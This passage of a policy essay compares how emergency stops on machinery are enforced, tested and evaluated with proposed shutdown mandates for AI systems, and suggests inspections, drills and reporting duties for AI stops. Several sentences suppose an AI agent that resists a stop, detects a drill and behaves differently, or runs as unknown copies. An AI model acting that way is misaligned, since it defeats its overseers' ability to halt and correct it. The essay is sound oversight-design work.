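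Machinery law gives the maker and the user separate duties, but it also makes one party answerable for the assembled line. An AI mandate could do the same by making the company that connects a model to its tools responsible for stopping the whole system, unless a written agreement names another party that can do it. That company would depend on the model developer and the cloud host to carry out the stop, but it may be much smaller than either and unable to compel them, so the mandate would also have to require both to cooperate.

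## Checking compliance and enforcing the duty

Manufacturers may assess the "vast majority" of machinery themselves, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018), so nobody else has to test most emergency stops before sale. The evaluation puts the sector at about 90,000 companies, nearly two-thirds of them with fewer than ten workers. Market surveillance authorities later check samples of the machines on sale, and labour inspectors check machines in workplaces.

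A manufacturer that skimps on safety can save a lot before anyone checks its machines, which gives some manufacturers a reason to take the risk. Cematex (2026), which represents European makers of textile machinery, estimates that safety measures easily add 10% to 30% to production costs. Its survey of manufacturers lists badly implemented emergency stops among the faults in non-compliant machines, which it says come mainly from China, Türkiye and India. Cematex's members compete with those imports, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the faults are.

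### How a case against a machine proceeds

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 governs market surveillance. In it, "corrective action" means anything a company does to end a breach, whether an authority demands it or the company acts on its own initiative (European Union, 2024). National machinery authorities coordinate through the Administrative Cooperation Group (ADCO). Machinery ADCO's *Good Practice Guide on Market Surveillance Interventions* (2014) predates the current Regulation and is not binding, but it explains how the authorities work.

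Suppose a Danish inspector finds that a German press restarts as soon as someone releases its emergency stop button. Under the guide, the case would go like this:

1. The Danish authority writes to the manufacturer, names the requirement that the press breaches, and asks for comments and the relevant technical documents.
2. If the answer does not satisfy the authority, it asks the manufacturer to correct the fault throughout Europe by a deadline, without prescribing how.
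3. The authority records the case in ICSMS, a confidential database that other authorities can read. If the risk is serious, it also sends an alert through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, formerly called RAPEX.
4. If the manufacturer does nothing, the authority orders it to correct, withdraw or recall the press. The order applies only in Denmark.
5. Denmark notifies the Commission and the other member states under the safeguard clause. If the Commission finds the order justified, the other countries must act too. If not, Denmark must lift it.

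An authority can issue an order immediately if the danger is urgent. Otherwise, a letter from the manufacturer describing the correction is normally enough to close the case, so officials may never test the repaired stop button. A voluntary correction does not trigger a safeguard notice, so a count of notices leaves out every manufacturer that cooperated.

### How little the figures reveal

Safety Gate carried a record 4,671 alerts in 2025, 13% more than the year before, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). *Cosmetics the most dangerous products on EU market* (EUbusiness, 2026) lists the largest groups as cosmetics (36%), toys (16%) and electrical appliances (11%). Most machinery is presumably in the remaining 37%, but these headline figures don't show how many alerts concerned a stop control. The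 increase may also reflect more diligent authorities rather than more dangerous products.

Joint campaigns, in which several countries test the same kind of product, come closer to measuring a failure rate. PROSAFE (2014), an association of market surveillance officers, reported that 68% of the lawnmowers in one campaign did not comply, and roughly a third of all the mowers had major faults. The 68% figure covers non-compliance in general. The inspectors were also looking for unsafe products, and PROSAFE warns that the results are not statistically valid for the whole market.

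Another campaign looked at emergency stops more directly but did not measure their reliability. Between 2012 and 2014, authorities surveyed firewood processors, which saw and split logs. Machinery ADCO (2015) reported that some electric and engine-driven machines had the usual red button. On tractor-driven machines, one traditional method is a cable that stops the tractor when pulled, but it works only if the user sets it up correctly each time. The inspectors did not analyse how well the control systems performed or examine the technical files in detail.

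The European Commission found the same gap across the whole sector. Its evaluation had little data on non-compliant products or market surveillance, and some of its conclusions extrapolate from a few data points. Article 6(9) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation should produce more data. Member states had to report on safety defects and accidents by July 2025 and must do so every five years after that. However, the duty covers only the categories in Annex I and any others whose absence from that list concerns a member state. Emergency stop devices are not in Annex I, so a member state has to report on them as a category only if their absence concerns it.

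More reporting will not help much if too few people inspect machines. In April 2026 the European Commission told its machinery expert group that market surveillance authorities had too few resources and that current rules failed to keep non-compliant products off the market. It planned to propose a revision of Regulation 2019/1020 in the third quarter of that year.

### A woodchipper that ran without its stop

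In a British case from February 2023, the fault was in the stop equipment itself. Crytec sold a woodchipper partly assembled and left customers to connect the wiring of the emergency stop bar. According to *Product Safety Report* (2023), a UK government notice, the chipper would run even if the wiring was unconnected or came loose during use. Someone drawn into the feed chute could then have hit the bar without effect. In the relay circuit described earlier, a loose wire stops the machine, so a user would notice the fault at once.

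The chipper was withdrawn from sale. Crytec redesigned the wiring and offered existing owners a replacement module that repaired the emergency stop without requiring them to return the machine.

The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Safety Alert*, a general warning to buyers of imported machinery, tells them to look for the CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration and the instructions. That check would have exposed the woodchipper, which had neither the marking nor a declaration, but it would not detect a false declaration.

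### What inspectors and courts find in workplaces

Labour inspectors can act before anyone gets hurt. According to HSENI's *Safety Alert* (2026), inspectors in Northern Ireland found that stone-working firms had bypassed or disabled safety devices on several machines to speed up production. The inspectors served enforcement notices and announced spot checks across the industry.

Prosecutions usually follow an injury. EU law leaves penalties to the member states, and the examples here are all British. In February 2019, a conveyor at Spartan Promenade Tiles caught an employee's glove and broke the employee's arm in three places. The building's emergency stop button did not work, so a colleague had to run to another building to have the machine switched off. The company had also removed a guard. HSM's *Tile manufacturer employee seriously injured* (2020) reports a fine of £10,000.

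At Factory Services UK, a maintenance engineer working alone at night reached through a hole in a conveyor casing, and the machine pulled in his arm. The area had no stop button. He waved at a security camera, but nobody came, and it took him 40 seconds to free himself. According to HSE's *Manufacturer fined after worker suffers life-changing injuries in conveyor incident*, workers had been using the hole for years to clear blockages, and the company's inspections and audits had missed it. A court fined the company £160,000 in September 2026.

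At Tarmac, moving frames trapped a worker's legs. A colleague saw this from a distance, ran over and pressed the emergency stop in time to prevent further injury. Tarmac still had to pay more than £600,000 because it had failed to keep people away from the frames (HSE's *Building materials manufacturer fined over £600,000 after worker suffers life-changing injuries* (2026)).

The fine was lowest for the company whose emergency stop button did not work and highest for the one whose button worked. British courts also consider a company's size and the seriousness of its failings, so the fines are weak evidence of how much the stops mattered. The Tarmac case does confirm that a working stop is no defence for missing safeguards.

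### What an inspector can test in minutes

An inspector can check the main requirements for an emergency stop without any instruments, once everyone is clear of the machine:

1. Press the button while the machine is running. All the hazardous movements it controls should stop.
2. Let go. The button should stay in.
3. Press the start control. Nothing should happen.
4. Release the button. The machine should still not move.
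5. Press the start control again. The machine should run.

This test would have revealed the dead button at Spartan in seconds. But it only covers existing buttons, and Factory Services had none near the hole. So the inspector also has to walk around the machine and work out where it could trap someone.

Finding a fault does not guarantee a repair either. WorkNest, a consultancy, describes how Thermal Engineering kept a lathe in use after someone had reported its faulty emergency footbrake. A worker's hand became entangled, he could not stop the machine immediately, and a court fined the company £40,000. Inspectors should ask to see fault reports as well as test the stop control.

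A successful press is also weak evidence of reliability. A stop that fails one time in ten would pass a single test 90% of the time, and performance level c requires far higher reliability. If a stop has two channels and one has failed, the other may still stop the machine, so the test would not reveal the fault.

For these questions the inspector needs the circuit diagram, the reliability calculation and, for a safety controller, the software version and test records. But PROSAFE (2022) reported that electric heaters failed physical tests in a campaign where over 90% of the technical documentation complied. A mandate that let an AI company prove that its stop works with paperwork alone would risk the same result.

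### Fines and audits in the US bill

Under H.R. 9917, the bill before the U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it lacked the required stop capability and up to $20 million for each day it defied an order. The Secretary would first have to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing, and would have to consider factors such as the gravity of the violation, the company's good faith, and whether it had disclosed the problem itself.

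A year of fines at the lower rate comes to $730 million, so a company just above the bill's $500 million revenue threshold could owe more than its system had earned. A company that earned $50 billion from its system would owe about 1.5% of that revenue, and might decide that paying was cheaper than complying. A cap set as a share of revenue would put similar pressure on both companies.

The bill requires an audit only after a company has confirmed that it has carried out an order. The Secretary may investigate earlier and demand documents and testimony, but the bill requires no routine test. A company's stop could therefore go untested until the first emergency. Market surveillance authorities can buy a lawnmower and test it in a laboratory, but an official who opened a customer account with an AI company could test only the controls that customers have. Inspectors need a right to see the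 company's own controls in use.

Another clause gives companies 30 days to correct a minor violation, or a technical defect that causes a violation. If they meet the deadline, the law treats the violation as if it had never happened. This resembles the chance that machine manufacturers get to correct faults voluntarily, and it gives companies less reason to hide what they find. But the 30 days start when someone discovers the defect, so a company might face no penalty for a stop that had been broken for a year if nobody had tested it.

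The clause also makes no exception for emergency orders. Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown and the company cannot carry it out because of a faulty login system. If the company repairs the system on day 29, it could argue that it has not violated the law, even though the model kept running for four weeks. The drafters should limit the clause to defects that a company finds before an order arrives.

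The public would learn little about any of this, because the bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy makes sense, since details of a stop system could help an attacker. Under machinery law, authorities keep case files confidential in ICSMS but publish alerts about dangerous products through Safety Gate. Similarly, the Secretary could publish whether each company passed a test without revealing how its stop system works.

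### Emergency exercises in the UK amendment

The regular emergency exercises in Sobel's amendment would do more to find faults in advance. They are meant to ensure that data centre operators can safely receive and carry out a minister's direction to shut down. An operator that broke the rules on exercises would commit an offence.

An exercise could reveal that the contact details were out of date or that the night shift had no authority to switch anything off. The amendment leaves it to the regulations to set how often exercises take place, and it does not require operators to report the results. Its duties fall on data centres, so an operator might show that it could switch off its servers while nobody checked whether the model's developer could stop the same system elsewhere.

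### What a routine test of an AI stop would show

The button test has a close equivalent for AI. The coding agent in the earlier example can work only while a separate stop program renews its one-minute permits. To test the stop, an inspector arrives unannounced, picks a running agent and asks whoever is on duty to stop it. The gateway's records show when the agent last acted on an outside system. While the stop is in place, the inspector asks for a new job, which should fail. The inspector then has someone release the stop, and nothing should start until a person orders it.

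Within an hour, the inspector would know whether the staff could find and use the control, how long the stop took, and whether it lasted. The inspector could repeat the test with the permit check disabled on either the server or the gateway, to see whether the other could stop the agent's outside actions by itself.

The inspector makes the decision to stop, so this test does not show whether the company would notice a problem. OpenAI could have passed it in July 2026 and still taken eleven days to connect its models to the intrusion at Hugging Face. A more demanding drill would have an agent do something suspicious but harmless without warning the staff, and measure the time until someone stopped it.

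Like the automated trials suggested earlier, the test shows little about an agent that resists, and its result may be out of date after the next update. A model that detects the drill may also behave differently in a real emergency, and the test would not cover copies of the agent that the company does not know about.

Testing a few agents is not enough for a company that runs thousands. If 1% of them lack a working stop, an inspector who tests 20 at random has only an 18% chance of finding any of them (1 − 0.99²⁰). The inspector could find agents outside the stop program's control more quickly by comparing the list of running agents with the program's records.

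A mandate should fine companies for skipping tests, but not for failing one if they promptly repair the fault. Companies that expect a fine for every failure will choose tests they are sure to pass. The US bill's 30-day rule already protects companies that find and correct technical defects, so Congress would mainly have to add a duty to look for them.

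## Measuring whether stops prevent harm

Inspectors can test whether an emergency stop works, but nobody seems to have measured how many injuries emergency stops prevent. Researchers usually start from accident reports, and if someone presses the button in time, there may be no accident to report. The colleague's quick reaction at Tarmac is on record only because the moving frames had already trapped the worker's legs.

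Comparing injury rates on machines with and without an emergency stop button would also fail to show whether the button prevents injuries. Most new machines in the EU have needed one since the early 1990s, so machines without one are mostly older or of an exempt type, such as hand-held tools. Newer machines also tend to have better guards, which could equally explain a lower injury rate.

### What accident studies record

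To judge from an accident how well emergency stops work, an investigator has to find out whether the machine had one, whether anyone could reach it, whether they pressed it, and whether they did so soon enough. Studies of many accidents rarely report all of this.

Winches on fishing boats provide some indirect evidence. *Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries Involving Fishing Vessel Winches* (Lucas, Woodward and Lincoln, 2013) uses federal records of 35 winch injuries on shrimp boats in the southern United States between 2000 and 2011, eight of them fatal. Injured workers who were alone on the boat were 5.8 times as likely to die as those who had company (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 15.9). Only two of the eight workers who died had injuries that nobody could have survived. Two workers who were alone suffocated because the winch cables compressed their chests. A second person might have stopped the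 winch in time, given first aid or called for help, so the figures don't show how much of the difference in deaths was due to stopping the winch.

The records contained no minor injuries, which Lucas and colleagues put down to underreporting. If a stop means a worker is bruised instead of losing an arm, the case probably goes unrecorded, so the records are a poor guide to how much harm stops prevent.

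In 2005 a US government team judged that an emergency stop button on the winch itself was the most effective protection on Alaskan boats that fish with large weighted nets. The team developed and tested such a button and licensed it to a manufacturer. Lucas and colleagues give no injury figures from before and after the button was introduced, and they call for research on how well the possible ways of stopping a shrimp winch would work.

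Dźwiarek's *An Analysis of Accidents Caused by Improper Functioning of Machine Control Systems* (2004) covers about 700 Polish accidents, collected through questionnaires, factory contacts and the labour inspectorate. Experts linked 144 of them to the operation of a machine, and 54 of those to its control system. Of the 54, 22 involved death or irreversible injuries such as amputations, compared with 7 of the other 90. In 58% of the control system accidents, the machine lacked a safety function that might have prevented the injury. The missing functions were mostly automatic, most often ones that monitor a guard or detect a person in the danger zone. Dźwiarek does not count emergency stops separately.

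*Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts of machinery* (Chinniah, 2015) examined 106 accident reports from Quebec. According to Gauthier and Chinniah, these accidents killed 75 people and seriously injured 31. The main causes included easy access to moving parts, missing or bypassed safeguards, and failure to lock machines off before working on them. An emergency stop can limit the harm from such failures but does not remove them.

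Investigations of single accidents show more about whether anyone could have pressed a stop button. The Massachusetts FACE Program, which investigates deaths at work, looked into a conveyor accident that nobody witnessed. It recommended guards, as well as working stop buttons along the conveyor or a stop cable running its full length. In another of the program's cases, someone found a worker with an arm caught in a conveyor about 20 minutes after the worker arrived. Machine Design's *Lockout/Tagout and Emergency Stops Missing in Grain-Conveyor Injury*, by contrast, describes an accident where an uninjured colleague was present and could have reduced the injury if there had been a stop near the end of the conveyor.

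A working emergency stop would not have prevented every death at a machine whose stop was broken. SafetyNow's training text *Shortcut across conveyor proves fatal* describes a worker who fell onto a conveyor whose emergency pull cords were broken. The investigators concluded that the worker could not have reached the cords and would not have had time to. Counting all deaths at machines with broken stops would include this one and overestimate how many deaths working stops could prevent.

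Researchers have tried to make stops easier to use. *Acoustic Countermeasures for Safety* (Fukaya and Egawa) investigated a device that recognises a cry for help and stops the machine, because a worker on an automated line may have no colleague nearby. *Study of the optimal placement of the emergency stop device* (Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2016) looked for the best position for a button, since people consider it hard to press one both quickly and reliably. Laboratory work like this can show whether people press a button in time under test conditions, but not how often they would do so in a real accident.

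### How often people defeat safeguards

An emergency stop matters most when other protection is missing, and two German surveys suggest that this is common. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes the first, which included questions to safety experts and an examination of about 200 machines. The full report from DGUV's predecessor gives the results of 940 questionnaires. On average, respondents estimated that people had permanently or temporarily bypassed just under 37% of protective devices. Companies' safety specialists put the share at just under a third.

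The 37% figure is therefore an average of opinions, mainly about metalworking firms, and nobody checked it by inspecting a random sample of machines. A DGUV press release also changed its meaning by applying it to "at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines". If ten machines have three guards each and workers have defeated 11 of the 30 guards, or about 37%, the defeated guards could be on as few as four machines or on all ten.

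In the second survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), 839 respondents estimated in 2020–22 that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. This doesn't prove an improvement since 2006, because the unit and the mix of industries had changed. In wood and metal processing, the closest match to the earlier survey, the estimate was 39.6% of machines.

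Most people who defeat a safeguard want to get on with their work. In the 2020–22 survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards. In the 202 cases in the 2006 report, defeating the device took about 12 minutes on average. Where workers had defeated a safeguard for automatic operation or setting-up, about 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. People who had defeated a device for one task usually left it defeated during automatic production.

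Operators rated the danger lower than inspectors and safety specialists did, with an average of 2.53 compared with 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. Accidents had happened on 27 of the 202 machines and near-accidents on 13, although the defeated safeguard was not necessarily the only cause.

Where managers tolerated defeating safeguards, respondents to the second survey estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The accident rates were 36.8% and 17.9%, respectively. Companies that tolerate defeated safeguards may also be careless in other ways, so tolerance may not explain the whole gap.

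EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) says that defeated safeguards reportedly cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany. This figure is probably also an estimate because, according to the 2006 report, accident statistics did not record tampering.

The 2020–22 survey covered guards and protective devices but not emergency stops, so it doesn't show how often people misuse emergency stops or press them too late. Workers have less reason to disable an emergency stop than a guard or protective device, because it rarely gets in their way. But they can misuse it by pressing it to switch the machine off at the end of a shift, and a count of presses would then overstate the number of emergencies.

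### The three-second mower blade

The United States has better data on a different kind of stop. Since mid-1982, new walk-behind rotary mowers have needed a control that the user must hold to keep the blade turning. When the user lets go, the blade must stop within three seconds. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Findings* (2013) reprint the agency's reasons for adopting the rule in 1979. It estimated that mower blades injured 77,000 people a year and that the whole rule would prevent or lessen about 60,000 of those injuries. Most of the benefit would come from the blade stop, and the rest from shields and related measures that keep feet away from the blade:

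| | Blade stop | Foot protection |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented or lessened per year | 46,500 | 13,000 |
| Savings per year, excluding pain and suffering | $165 million | $46 million |
| Added cost of a year's new mowers | $167 million | $22 million |
| Cost per injury | About $3,600 | About $1,700 |

The blade stop was expected to help far more people than shielding, but shielding cost less per injury prevented, which fits machinery law's preference for guards over stops. On these figures the blade stop roughly broke even. They leave out pain and suffering, which would strengthen the case for it, since the agency expected the whole rule to prevent 6,800 finger amputations a year. They also ignore timing, which would weaken the case because buyers pay at once while the savings arrive over the mower's life of about eight years.

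The agency also planned for users who would try to get around the control. According to CPSC's *Power Lawnmowers*, people used to clear clippings by hand with the engine running because they did not want to restart it. If letting go of the handle stopped the engine, they would have a reason to disable the control. The 1979 rule therefore required mowers that worked this way to have a powered restart. The current text, in LegalFix's *Walk-behind rotary power mower controls*, makes exceptions for some manually started engines, so not every mower sold since has the design on which the forecast was based.

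It is harder to tell what happened to injuries afterwards. The table combines the 1979 findings with figures from CPSC (1974), CPSC's *Lawn Mower Safety*, a later CPSC fact sheet, and a study cited in *An Unusual Lawn Mower Injury*.

| Period | Injuries per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 60,500 | Emergency-room cases, power mowers |
| 1977 | 77,000 | Blade contact only |
| 1986 | 37,000 | Hospital-treated cases, walk-behind mowers, all causes |
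| 2005–2015 | 84,944 | Lawn mowers generally, all causes |
| 2013–2015 | 35,000 | Emergency-room cases, walk-behind mowers, all causes |

The apparent fall from 77,000 injuries to 37,000 is not sound evidence that the rule halved them, because the 77,000 may include people who never went to hospital. The apparent 40% rise from 60,500 to 84,944 is also unreliable, because the 84,944 may include injuries from riding mowers, which the rule does not cover.

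The two figures for walk-behind mowers are the most comparable, but both date from after the rule. If mowers last eight years, about half of those in use in 1986 would have been older than the rule. Injuries should have kept falling as people replaced those older mowers, yet the later figure is only 5% lower. The US population grew by about a third between the two figures, so the injury rate per person did fall, but more people may also have switched to riding mowers or hired someone to cut the grass.

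*Labeling and performance standards for product safety* (1996), an evaluation published in an economics journal, found that the blade stop reduced injuries but the accompanying warning label had no measurable effect. This is the best evidence for the rule. CPSC said in 1999 that its standard had substantially reduced mower injuries, but it was judging its own work, and Petty notes that critics have often called the agency's estimates biased.

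Rubin (1991), an economist who had worked at the agency, was more sceptical. *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety?* argued that no reliable public evidence showed that any of the agency's policies had saved lives. The agency lacked good data on how much people used each product, and it counted accidents "associated with" a product even if the product hadn't caused them. Safety rules might also make users less careful. These are fair criticisms of the raw injury figures, but Rubin wrote before the 1996 evaluation, and the mower rule was meant mainly to save fingers and toes, not lives.

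### Why an automatic stop is easier to evaluate

The mower's control stops the blade whenever the user lets go, so a researcher mainly needs to know which mowers have it. With an emergency stop button, the researcher would also need to know whether somebody noticed the danger and could reach the button. The mower rule had a clear starting date, and older mowers stayed in use for years, so mowers with and without the control could be compared. Manufacturers must also keep written test records for at least three years, according to PolicyRisk's *CPSC Renews Paperwork for Safe Walk-Behind Lawn Mowers*, and these provide evidence of how new blades perform.

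The size of the effect matters too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two injury rates, r₁ and r₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many machines in each group, observed for a year:

n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Americans would have had about 43 million walk-behind mowers, assuming sales of 5.4 million a year and a life of eight years. The estimate of 77,000 injuries gives a yearly rate of 1.8 per 1,000 mowers, and preventing 46,500 of them would lower it to 0.7. A study would need about 17,000 mowers in each group to detect that drop. If a factory machine seriously injured someone once in 1,000 years of operation, and an emergency stop button prevented a fifth of those injuries, a study would need about 350,000 machines in each group, and one group would have to run without buttons.

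### What an evaluation of AI stops would need

AI companies can collect much of what accident researchers lack, because their systems can record every command and its time.

| Data | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and the reason for each | How often people need the stop | Staff also use it for routine shutdowns |
| Near misses | How often an agent came close to doing harm | Companies report fewer if each report may bring a fine |
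| Time to halt | Whether noticing, deciding, transmitting or halting takes longest | The clock starts at the first alert instead of the first harmful action |
| False stops | How much useful work the stop interrupts | Staff call a stop false because no harm followed |
| Results of unannounced drills | Whether staff can respond | The drills are easier than real incidents |
| Disabled or bypassed stops | How often an agent ran without one | Companies only find the cases they look for |

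The counts also need a measure of use, which the mower data lacked. If one company stops agents 40 times in 2 million hours of operation and another stops them 10 times in 100,000 hours, the second company's rate is five times as high. That could mean its agents are worse or its staff are more alert, so the reason for each stop matters as much as the number of stops.

The German surveys are a reason to track false stops closely. Engineers whose agents keep halting for no good reason have the same motive to disable the stop as a machine operator has to disable a guard that blocks the view. A rise in false stops may therefore be a warning that someone will soon disable the stop.

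For AI, researchers may be able to estimate the harm that a stop prevented. Nobody can let a press finish its stroke to see whether it would have crushed a hand. But if a company saves an AI agent's state when stopping it, the company can continue the run in a closed copy of the environment with simulated payments and messages. If the agent pays another forged invoice in 70 of 100 such runs, the stop probably prevented a loss. The estimate would be rough, because the copy can't reproduce how other people would have reacted, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

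Companies could also randomly assign half of their low-risk agents to a monitor that halts them automatically and the other half to one that alerts a person, then compare the harm and lost work in each group. Every agent would still have a stop, so companies would not have to leave anyone unprotected.

Drills produce results sooner than real incidents, but one company will rarely run enough of them to estimate its success rate precisely. If staff halt the agent in time in 17 of 20 drills, their true success rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. Pooling results from many companies would narrow that range, provided they all define "in time" the same way.

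### What the proposals would collect

None of the main AI stop mandates would gather all of this:

| Data | EU AI Act | US AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | In the system's own logs, if the provider designs them to record stops | Shutdowns that the government orders | Ministers' directions, which they report to Parliament |
| Near misses | No general duty to report them | Some, because a covered incident need not cause harm | No general duty to report them |
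| Time to halt | No | Partly, from the company's confirmation of an order | Not expressly |
| False stops | No | No | No |
| Drill results | No | No | Operators hold exercises but need not report the results |

The US bill comes closest to covering near misses, but its exclusion for structured testing would leave out many of the most informative cases. Its incident reports would also omit every stop that worked before an incident happened.

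Congress could amend the bill to require companies to report each year how many stops they made, the reasons for them, how long the agents took to halt, the results of drills, and how many hours the agents ran. The bill's confidentiality rule would keep individual reports from the public, so the Secretary of Homeland Security should have to publish combined figures. Companies should start recording this data before the duty takes effect, because otherwise researchers will again have no reliable earlier figures for comparison.
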